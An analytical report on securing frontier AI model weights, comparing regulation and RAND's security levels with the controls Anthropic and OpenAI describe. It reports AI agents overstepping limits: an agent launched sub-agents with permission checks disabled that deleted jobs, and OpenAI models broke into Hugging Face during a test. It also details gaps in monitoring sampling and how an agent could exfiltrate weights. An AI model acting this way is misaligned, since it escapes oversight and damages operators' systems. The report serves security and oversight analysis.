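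An appendix to the Code lists objectives for hardening the interfaces to model weights in use and gives a measure that would meet each one. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly as a public summary of how it follows the Code, so comparing the two documents shows how much of the detail reaches the public.

| Objective in the Code | Measure the Code lists | Closest item in OpenAI's framework |
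|---|---|---|
| Prevent unnecessary access | Authorise only the people and software that need it, with multi-factor authentication, and check at least every six months | Authorised staff only, with "regular review" |
| Reduce software flaws and data leaks | Have the security team review every interface thoroughly, or run automated checks to the strictest standard used for sensitive code | No specific item for interfaces |
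| Make copying the weights harder | Harden the interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of output | Rate limits and monitoring |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | Limit the number of people whose access does not pass through a hardened interface | Screening, monitoring and approval by several people, but no head count |

OpenAI describes its list as incomplete, so a gap in the right-hand column doesn't mean that the company lacks the control.

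The Code's last measure includes RAND's main idea of limiting how many people work outside the hardened interfaces. Unlike RAND, the Code doesn't set a number for that group or require an isolated network. A company that cut the group from 800 people to 700 could argue that it had limited the group's size.

Signatories can also replace a listed measure with another if it achieves the same objective and they justify the change. A company could therefore keep the same number of people with raw weight access and argue that close monitoring reduces the insider risk just as well. Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as their models become more capable. This flexibility is sensible when nobody has tested which controls work best, but it means that outsiders can't conclude from a signature alone that a company has reduced raw weight access.

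Other provisions cover risks that the interfaces don't address. Companies must keep an internal register of every device and location that stores weights, which would help them follow RAND's advice to centralise all copies. They must also control copying to devices they don't manage, and decrypt weights only for legitimate use and only in temporary memory. They should use confidential computing "as appropriate". They run background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably get access to the weights or to the systems that control them, test staff integrity periodically, and confine models so the models can't copy themselves out.

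The Code also requires companies to give adequate access to teams that evaluate a model for dangerous abilities, including independent outside ones, which conflicts with keeping interfaces narrow. Where appropriate, this access includes the model's internal activity, gradients and logits, as well as versions with the fewest safety measures. The extraction experiments showed that internal activity, gradients and logits leak the most about a model through an interface. Companies must take the security risk of such access into account, but they have to work out for themselves how to give an evaluator gradients without giving away much of the model.

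The security duties also have a large exemption for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. This makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one anyone can download, but more closed models become exempt as open ones improve. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models when one is weaker overall but better at, say, finding software vulnerabilities.

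Regulators see far more than the public does. Before putting a model on the market, a company must give the EU's AI Office a report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The office can allow the report to arrive up to 15 working days after the model goes on the market. The report must state the Security Goal, list all the security measures, and explain how they meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's report, which the Code gives as an example. It must also include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality permits. An official could therefore ask whether a company meets SL3 and why it deviated from the measure on head counts. Companies have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove details that are commercially sensitive or would help an attacker.

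The Code also requires a company to notify the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious security breach, including the exfiltration of weights. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, even if nobody moved them, and a model copying itself. These reports would be the best evidence of whether restricted access works, but they go to the authorities and not to the public.

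The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so companies that signed had a year to adapt without risking a penalty. Since that date, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order recalls, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

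### Guidance and law in the United States

In April 2024, a month before RAND's final report, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies from four other countries published guidance on deploying AI systems securely. They advised organisations to harden the interfaces to model weights, for example by having them return only the data a task needs. They also recommended storing weights in isolation, for example in a protected vault or a hardware security module. Both are among RAND's main ideas, though the guidance covers them in only a few lines. The guidance is voluntary, covers deployed systems but not research, and requires no reporting that would show who follows it.

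In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department announced in May 2025, just before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it was withdrawing the rule, so the rule is little evidence of how companies handle weights today.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026 and is based on disclosure. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not set a security level, limit how many people can access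 the weights or require narrow interfaces, so a company could meet this part of the law by accurately describing weak security.

But under the law, a large developer also risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it. Statements in these frameworks are therefore stronger evidence than the pledges of 2023, which had no legal consequences of this kind. The penalty also gives companies a reason to be vague. A developer that published a cap of 100 people would break the law by authorising a 101st, while one that promised "strictly limited" access would have a good defence after authorising 500.

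California's law does less than the EU Code to reveal thefts. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, but unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a complete copy of a company's best model, the company could have nothing to report under this clause, while a signatory of the Code would have to tell the AI Office within five days. California also keeps individual incident reports out of public records.

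The legal force of a promise depends on which document contains it. OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so the state could hold it to its statements that it limits who can reach the weights through an interface, and at what rate. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider, recommendation of SL4 and plans for isolated environments all come from voluntary texts. The company can revise these with board approval or, in the roadmap's case, whenever it updates its goals.

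## What developers say they have built

Anthropic and OpenAI have described some of their existing controls in security posts, a report on one set of safeguards, and regular risk reports. A control can stop staff from reading the weights, let them read the weights but limit how much data leaves, or only add an approval and a log entry. Nearly all the controls they have described leave some people able to read the weights.

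Their accounts are a poor guide to the rest of the industry. Google, for example, designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, so it faces a different problem from Anthropic, which uses computing power from several providers.

### A speed limit on data leaving Anthropic

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes what the company did to meet its ASL-3 standard for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic counted more than 100 new security controls and explained a few in detail. It regarded most of these as ordinary good practice, but described one, a limit on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights, as "more unique, experimental".

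The limit relies on the large size of the weight files. Anthropic expected eventually to set it so low that a thief who had broken through most other defences would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. In May 2025 the limits were still "preliminary", but they had already been useful because the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems before it could restrict it.

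Anthropic has not published the bandwidth limit in these reports, and the strength of the control depends almost entirely on it. Copying out 2 TB of weights would take under six hours at 100 MB a second, 23 days at 1 MB a second, and more than six years at 10 KB a second.

Anthropic's approach also differs from RAND's interface B, which makes a theft take years even if nobody is watching. Anthropic relies on slowing a thief down long enough for its security team to notice and respond, so the right limit depends on how fast the team reacts. If a thief compressed a 2 TB model to about 143 GB, the same ratio that Brown and colleagues achieved on a small model with little loss of ability, the limit would have to be below about 1.7 MB a second for a team that needs a day, or about 40 MB a second for one that needs an hour.

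A patient thief might also transfer the weights too slowly to trigger the alarm. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described the limits more modestly, as making the theft of multi-terabyte weights "more time-consuming and detectable".

### A second person for every request

Anthropic's other main control applies to employees who need access to the weights. They must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic discussed this control as early as July 2023.

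Requiring a second person's approval fits RAND's SL3 rule against standing access and makes a single hijacked account much less useful to an outsider. But an employee can still reach the raw weights once the second person agrees, and RAND would allow that at SL3 only on an isolated network.

The approver also has to judge a reason that a dishonest researcher can easily supply. Someone whose job is fine-tuning has a good reason to load a checkpoint on most working days and would give the same reason on the day of a theft, so an honest approver who suspects nothing could let the theft through.

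Anthropic reported in February 2026 that employees who review the commands its coding agents propose seemed to be a weak check, even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. It suspected that reviewers had grown less cautious because almost none of the commands they saw were malicious. Requests for weights are probably rarer, and colleagues may take them more seriously, but nearly all of them are honest too.

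### Controls that work mainly against outsiders

The February report lists ten notable controls for weight security. Several of them limit where and how someone can use valid credentials:

- Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can sign in to systems containing weights.
- The systems reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, so a stolen login token should be useless on an attacker's own machines.
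- Cloud policies prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour.

The remaining controls are hardware security keys, a list of programs that may run on staff devices, separation between networks of different sensitivity, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic also runs automatic tests to check that machines meant to be isolated from each other cannot communicate.

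Together these measures would seriously hinder a criminal who had tricked an employee into giving up a password. They do much less against a researcher with an approved laptop and an approved request. Copying 2 TB over a 10-gigabit link takes 27 minutes, which fits within an hour-long session, so the company depends mostly on the bandwidth limit, the storage rule and the monitoring to stop that researcher.

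Code review, which RAND uses to keep interface A safe, covers only part of this work. According to Anthropic, people review the large majority of significant code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code, which staff add to the main shared codebase less consistently. If researchers can run unreviewed code on machines that hold weights, protecting the weights depends mainly on the limit on outgoing data, as in interface B.

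The February report again excludes sophisticated insiders, but Anthropic explained the exclusion more bluntly than it had in 2025. It wrote that defending against such insiders, and against states with novel attacks, would take more security investment than it had made so far.

### The interface Anthropic considered but did not start with

In February 2026, Anthropic published seven candidates for ambitious security research, listed in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of old targets. One was a pilot in which every use of its models, including internal research and training, would go through APIs instead of "interaction with raw model weights". This is essentially RAND's interface A extended to a whole company.

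A company has no reason to pilot something it already does everywhere, so some of Anthropic's research or training must still have involved raw weights at the time. The list doesn't show how much. Most researchers may already have been using an internal service, with only specialised teams loading checkpoints directly. Two other candidates were a pilot of continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles and a study of whether confidential computing could cover a model's whole development, so these weren't general practice either.

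Anthropic had promised to start one to three projects by April. It started two, neither of which was the API pilot. The first was a small-scale simulation of research under extreme security, including isolated networks. The second was a technique for proving that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered the model.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that most of its work on the first project had gone into building prototype environments and running workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity. RAND's experts had disagreed about this loss, but Anthropic published no figures for it. Anthropic had also listed the controls it would need and started putting them into production. It had not focused on the matching physical controls, without which an isolated network is not yet interface C.

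The second project produced a working check on live traffic, and Anthropic now signs all of its internal token traffic. The signing has caught one harmless fault so far. It is meant to detect tampering, but it might eventually help against theft too, because Rinberg and colleagues used a related check to limit how much of a model an attacker could hide in the model's answers.

An incident at Anthropic's suppliers illustrates how an interface can protect weights even when outsiders gain access to the models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second Risk Report, describes the incident. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most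 capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights.

Two weeks of unauthorised use is a serious lapse, but Anthropic could end that use by cancelling a key, which would not have worked against a copy of the weights.

### Exceptions and redactions

In May 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps, which implies that some people or systems could then get around at least some of the controls. RAND had insisted that there be no way to bypass its approval rule, since a single bypass would be enough for a thief.

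According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. The February list had only one visible redaction, on the two-person rule. Anthropic may have found more weaknesses, or it may have described old ones more fully in the unredacted report. Either way, the public list overstates how well those six controls work, by an unknown amount.

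Anthropic also wrote in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. The claim is credible for Anthropic itself, since a company gains little by exaggerating its own weakness, but less certain for its competitors, whose systems it can't inspect.

Anthropic expected protecting model weights to become harder for three reasons. New computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security. Models and the ambitions of the people who want them are advancing faster than defences. And as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models or imitate them through their outputs, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive. Narrowing the public interface therefore makes protecting the weights more important.

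The first of these problems is large. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly from Anthropic. Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders and an approval process for deploying models, but it relies on the partners' staff to apply them. After reading Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In the same month as the filing, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it was building more of its own.

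Keeping a model inside the company avoids some of this exposure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unnamed "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, that Anthropic intends to use only internally. Its weights don't have to be on the machines that serve the public, but they still have to be on those that run the model for Anthropic's own staff and agents.

### AI agents on Anthropic's systems

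Anthropic watches its internal agents mainly by having other models read samples of what they do. In February 2026, a monitoring model examined at least 10% of the code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. It flagged around 10,000 cases a week. After automatic filtering and summarising, a researcher read about 20 full transcripts. In tests, the monitor caught between 91% and 100% of simulated attacks, although most of the attacks came from older models, which may be worse at hiding them.

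By August, the sampling rate varied widely with the type of traffic:

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent tools | All |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Answers with extended reasoning that involve using tools | 5% |
| Other API traffic that involves using tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

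These figures come from ai.rud.is, which also pointed out that the agents' attacks on outside systems that summer were all in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, any single action has a 1 in 500 chance of being examined, and an agent that took 500 suspicious steps would have a 63% chance of having at least one examined. But copying a checkpoint may take only one command, and the monitors check the record afterwards, when the copy may already have left.

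According to the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring did not cover that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record.

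ai.rud.is doesn't specify whether the sensitive resources included weights. The case still matters for weight security, because the agents had an employee's reach without the oversight that was supposed to come with it. They came to light only because they broke something. An agent that had quietly copied a file would have caused no such disruption. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the switched-off permission checks, but its offline monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

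Anthropic may be starting to treat agents separately from the people who launch them. *Team Pillars*, apparently a guide for job candidates but hosted outside the company's website, describes long-running agents as "a new class of identity". The team is adapting the access systems that protect the weights to support these agents. An agent with its own identity could have fewer permissions than its user. For example, a researcher might be able to load a checkpoint that her coding assistant could not. The guide does not specify whether any agent is currently allowed to read weights.

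Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, one of which is copying itself out. It argues that it would catch such an attempt and limit the harm. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, was not convinced. He noted that one set of evaluations had unintentionally given models open internet access 141,006 times, and that Anthropic found out only through a review prompted by events at OpenAI.

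That failure weakens the argument that Anthropic would notice unusual connections to the outside. It doesn't show that a model could have reached its own weights, since an evaluation can run a model through an interface that never exposes the weights.

### OpenAI's controls

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI argued that it can't simply keep its weights offline, because nearly all their usefulness depends on their being online. It must store them on the machines that answer customers and on those that researchers use to train new models. It acknowledged that the research machines, and the credentials that give access to them, are another target for attackers.

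The argument is right about where the weights have to be, but it doesn't show that researchers need read access to them, which RAND's interface A is meant to avoid.

OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes an internal service called AccessManager, which controls who can use which resources. Staff search for what they need, and a version of GPT-4 suggests the narrowest suitable role. A person then checks the suggestion, and some roles need approval from several people. The service is meant to move staff away from broad roles that give them more access than their work requires. Such roles are a common reason so many people at a company have access to sensitive files.

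Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarised the measures specific to unreleased weights. OpenAI required several people to approve access, connected the weight storage through private network links, restricted outgoing traffic, and used undisclosed detection methods. The summary doesn't specify whether OpenAI restricted the traffic's destination or volume. A list of permitted destinations would stop someone from sending weights to an unknown server, but it wouldn't limit the size of a file sent to an approved server.

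Approving a grant of access may also be a looser control than Anthropic's rule, which applies to each request. If two managers approve a researcher's role in January, she can copy a checkpoint in June without further approval.

Later statements gave little new information about controls on insiders. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported significant investment in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for its research infrastructure, including unreleased weights, but did not describe them. It promised that access at its data centres in other countries would need its direct approval, and that it would monitor and audit that access. It added that some advanced models might be too risky for certain sites. Keeping them out of those sites would reduce the number of places that hold the most valuable weights.

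OpenAI made larger changes in the summer of 2026, after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI said it now requires stronger isolation between the rest of its systems and programs that run model-written or other untrusted code. It separated high-risk work from the internet so that a single breach should not be enough to get out. It was also removing shared services that might be vulnerable and reducing standing privileges, which had evidently given some staff or programs permanent access they did not need.

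OpenAI never mentions weights in that announcement. The isolation would do little about a researcher whose approved script loads a checkpoint for legitimate work.

OpenAI also expanded a monitoring system that examines the actions and reasoning of its models for signs of data theft, among other things. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something concerning. If a critical security boundary appears to be at risk, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This can take an hour, so the network limits have to hold against a fast theft until staff respond.

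The system monitors models, so it might not detect a person copying files. It adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also accepted delays. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August many jobs involving its Astra model had yet to move to the new environments.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November 2026 the company's frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A 10-gigabit link carries about 44 GB in that time, or 2% of a 2 TB file. But someone has to notice the problem and give the order first, and stopping a model's output doesn't necessarily stop a file transfer.

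### The controls beside RAND's three interfaces

The reported controls are mostly additions to a system in which authorised staff can still read the weights.

| Control | Company and status | Effect on raw weight access | Closest RAND interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use models through an API | Both, operating | Customers never have it | A |
| All research and training go through APIs | Anthropic, a candidate in February 2026 but not one of the first two projects | Would remove it for most staff | A |
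| Speed limit on outgoing data | Anthropic, operating | Remains, but limits output | B, with no published limit |
| Restricted outgoing traffic and isolated workloads | OpenAI, operating | Remains, but data has fewer ways out | Part of B |
| Isolated research environments | Anthropic, prototypes | Could limit it to people inside | C |
| Approval by a second person, with expiry | Anthropic, operating | Remains, after approval | None |
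| Approval by several people to grant access | OpenAI, operating in 2024 | Remains, after approval | None |
| Approved devices, locations and storage | Anthropic, operating | Remains, on approved systems | None |
| Monitoring of staff and agents | Both, operating with gaps | Remains, with a partial record | None |

RAND's SL3 includes most of the measures without a matching interface too, but as additions to the interfaces, not replacements for them.

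The comparison may understate what the companies have done. Either could have an internal training service that it has never described, and a large company that trains models constantly has reasons to build one, such as sharing chips efficiently. Such a service would reduce access to raw weights even if the company hadn't built it for security.

### What the companies could count

The most useful unpublished number is how many people can get access to the weights. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, but not how many could request access. It must be able to find out, because its approval system has to process every request. It could publish how many people obtained access each quarter, how long they kept it and how often the second person refused to approve a request.

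Developers have good reason to keep some details secret. A thief who knew the exact limit on transfer speed could stay just below it, and one who knew the gaps in monitoring could use them. The number of people with access to the weights is much less helpful to an attacker, since it identifies nobody, and RAND has published its suggested caps on that number. Companies may withhold the figure partly because critics could use it to judge them.

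Anthropic has nevertheless published embarrassing facts about itself, including the deleted jobs and an eleven-month period in which safeguards against biological misuse were off for its data-labelling suppliers. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic, welcomed how much the company had voluntarily disclosed, assuming it had not left out the worst. He also noted that the trust that helps govern Anthropic can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

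These admissions make the descriptions of the controls more believable, but don't show how well they work against a determined insider. Anthropic has used outside auditors, who suggested improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls, and red teams that simulated attacks. It did not publish how far a tester with a researcher's credentials could get, or how long it took anyone to notice.

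## What outside reviews and known incidents show

Anthropic and OpenAI have described many of their controls, but not how far a determined insider could get past them. Outsiders have tried to judge this, and a few leaks, court cases and break-ins show what people and AI agents have taken or gained access to.

### The December 2026 security reviews

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the assessments, saying RAND had done them without access to its internal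 systems. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

Brianna Rosen, a former official on the White House National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, thought the companies' spending on security did not match the dangers they describe, and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

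Neither remark specifies which measures are missing, but Rosen also wanted the companies to improve security by isolating their systems from outside networks, controlling their suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access to sensitive information, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. She therefore seems to think too many employees still have access. She also wanted the US government to share classified threat assessments with the companies.

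Anthropic's objection to the method is fair. A reviewer without internal access has to rely on published documents, interviews and past incidents, and can't inspect permissions or try to copy a file. But this could make the rating too high as easily as too low, because an outsider may miss both controls that a company keeps secret and weaknesses in its published controls, like the caveats Anthropic redacted from its August risk report.

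The rating is also consistent with Anthropic's statement in that report that it could not protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the company meets SL3, rather than whether it is close to SL4.

### What a rating near SL3 implies about weight access

SL3 is the lowest level at which RAND requires narrow interfaces, so a company that fully met the SL3 benchmark would no longer let anyone read the weights directly outside an isolated network. A company just below SL3 may still have such interfaces, because the benchmark also covers staff vetting, code approval and storage. For example, a company could require all its researchers to access the weights through a gateway and still fall short because it doesn't screen its staff often enough.

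A company could also be rated at SL3 without having the interfaces. RAND defines each level by the attackers a system should stop, and gives the benchmark as one set of measures that should achieve this. A reviewer might decide that a company's good passwords, monitoring and network controls would probably stop a criminal gang, even though the company might fail a line-by-line check against the benchmark.

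A single overall rating can also hide large differences between controls, since a company may be ahead of it on some and behind it on others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on the security of companies' internal models, points out that Anthropic limits which programs may run on staff devices, a measure RAND places at SL4. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but it does this in the network's software, while SL4 requires it in hardware.

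Other evidence suggests that access to the weights is part of Anthropic's shortfall. Its standard does not cover insiders with access, whom SL3 is supposed to stop, and in February 2026 Anthropic was still only considering a pilot of APIs for all research and training. These two facts are stronger evidence about narrow interfaces than the rating is. There is less evidence about OpenAI, whose framework mentions hardened interfaces but doesn't specify how many staff have to use them.

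### Earlier judgements and a proposal from a critic

Outsiders had reached similar conclusions before. In June 2024, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, reported on an investigation of security at leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say* (2024), the investigation found that security measures were often lacking and that many staff had a cavalier attitude to safety. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security staff estimated that most companies were at SL2 to SL3 and that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development.

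| Assessment | Companies | Judgement | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | Several, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Security often lacking | Gives no level on a common scale |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Most leading companies | SL2 to SL3 | One specialist's estimate for a whole industry |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | Leading companies | Broadly SL3 | Relies on public documents and reported incidents |
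| Reviews reported in December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | At or just below SL3 | Unnamed sources; no internal access, according to Anthropic |

The ratings are weak evidence of slow progress from SL2 to SL3, because different people made them by different methods and nobody published a list of the measures each company met. They are also unlikely to be independent, because the specialists read the same company reports and often know each other. But the specialists agree that no leading company is close to SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by state hackers.

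*Closing the AI Security Gap* also proposes a different way to decide which weights need the most protection. It argues that a company's most dangerous models are probably ones that outsiders never see, including versions without refusals, versions trained to be better at hacking, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. Companies would list all such models, automatically sort them by risk, and protect any that are riskier than their best public model against at least the state hackers that SL4 is meant to stop.

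This could make access rules easier to accept, because a company could test strict limits on a few models before applying them to everyone. The inventory would also help with RAND's advice to centralise all copies, since companies tend to forget small research variants. But strict protection achieves little for versions that differ from the public model only in having no refusals if the public model's weights are easier to steal. A thief could take those weights and remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The proposal makes more sense for models that are more capable than anything the company has released.

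### What the public scorecards measure

Public scorecards compare more companies than the security reviews do, but contain very little about weights. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence goes up to June 3, before that summer's incidents.

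| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute says it can't assess what companies do to protect their weights, because they rarely disclose it. Its closest measure is an indicator called "risk treatment", which is part of the grade for safety frameworks. The indicator covers containment (controlling access to models), safeguards on deployed models, and proof that the measures work. If a reviewer counted every part equally, containment would make up 1/72 of a company's overall grade, or about 1.4%. Containment is also broader than weight security, and the reviewers see only what a company has written about it.

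The indicators for this grade come from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. SaferAI shared its evidence with the institute, whose reviewers did their own scoring. The two scorecards therefore overlap, and doing well on both mainly shows that a company writes detailed policies.

According to the institute's evidence, the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's levels but refers to RAND's goals and principles "rather than the benchmarks". The caps on staff access and the narrow interfaces are in the benchmarks, so Google DeepMind could aim to stop the same attackers as RAND's SL3 while leaving far more people with raw access to the weights than the benchmarks allow. The company told the institute that it had fully implemented every safeguard its framework required for the risks it had found. OpenAI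 said it was still implementing its own framework.

The survey gives more information about outside testers than about staff. It asked companies for the highest level of access they gave an external evaluator before releasing a model. None of the companies that answered chose the top option, direct access to the model's internal activity or weights. OpenAI gave testers a version without refusals through an API, and Google DeepMind gave them an API with some safety filters turned off. So these companies already use narrow interfaces for outside testers, but those testers are far fewer than the companies' own researchers and mostly need only the model's answers.

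### Weights that did leak

In at least three cases, someone has published weights that a company meant to keep under control.

The earliest of these incidents was at NovelAI, a small company that sells AI writing and image tools. In October 2022, an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the weights of its image model soon spread on file-sharing networks. RAND's advice to keep weights in a few controlled places addresses this weakness. If the model had been reachable only through a server that ran it, the intruder would have got the source code but not the model.

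In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, and gave approved researchers the files for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone leaked the complete files through a link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but couldn't recall the files people had already downloaded, and hobbyists were soon running the models on their own laptops.

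Every approved researcher had a full copy of the model files, so the leak didn't require a break-in at Meta. Nevo's leak calculation for employees also applies to these researchers. If Meta had approved 1,000 of them and been 99.9% sure that each one wouldn't leak the files, the chance of no leak would have been only 37%. A narrow interface would have prevented the leak, but Meta wanted outside researchers to study and modify the models freely, and no interface available in 2023 would have allowed all of that.

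In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a compressed model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its answers were so similar to those of the best model from Mistral, a French AI company, that people suspected a leak. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer for the leak. Mistral had given the customer the weights so that the customer could run the model itself, which is the last of the five settings RAND considered.

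The leaked copy of Mistral's model was already rounded to about 5 bits per weight or fewer, as RAND had assumed a thief's copy would be. A model of that size takes up about 45 GB at 5 bits, so it fits on a cheap memory stick. Mensch also said that the copy carried a watermark, the defence that Brown and colleagues considered the most attractive of the three they tried. The watermark may have helped Mistral trace the leak, but it didn't prevent it.

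A narrow interface would have helped only if Mistral could have given the customer a sealed device that ran the model without releasing its weights. The closest option in 2024 was confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100. It was new and wouldn't have withstood a customer with physical access and enough skill, but it would probably have stopped an enthusiastic employee.

In two of the three cases, the leaked copy came from an outside organisation that had received the weights legitimately. Limits on a company's own staff would not have prevented either leak. Every new computing partner that holds a copy adds the same risk.

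### Staff accused of taking secrets

Court cases against employees of AI companies have mostly been about documents and code. In the most serious case, a US jury in January 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to prosecutors, he began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. He was meanwhile setting up his own company in China. Google didn't detect what he was doing until December 2023.

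Ding took no model weights, and a narrow interface would not have stopped him, because output limits work only for things as large as weights. At 3 KB a page, the 2,000 pages he took come to about 6 MB. That is less than 1% of the monthly quota RAND suggested for one researcher on its output-limited server, and it would take 15 hours to send over a connection capped at 400 KB an hour.

In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok model to storage he controlled before taking a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to get trade secrets, including source code. A judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The accusations were mainly about documents and source code, which an engineer can normally read on a work laptop.

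These cases could slightly support RAND's view that weights are easier to protect than ideas. People with access to both weights and documents may take the documents because they are easier to copy unnoticed, or because a new employer can use them without having to explain where a whole model came from. But lawsuits are a poor guide to how often employees steal weights. A company that lost its best model to a foreign intelligence service would have little to gain by suing, and the thief might be out of reach.

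### Break-ins that reached something else

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the company told its staff and board that April but did not disclose the breach to the public, who learned of it only when the New York Times reported it in 2024. The hacker is not believed to have reached algorithms, training data or customer data.

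A narrow interface wouldn't have prevented this, and might have increased the hacker's interest in such conversations. When people can't read the weights, an attacker has more reason to learn how the gateway works, who maintains it and which exceptions exist, all of which staff discuss in chat messages.

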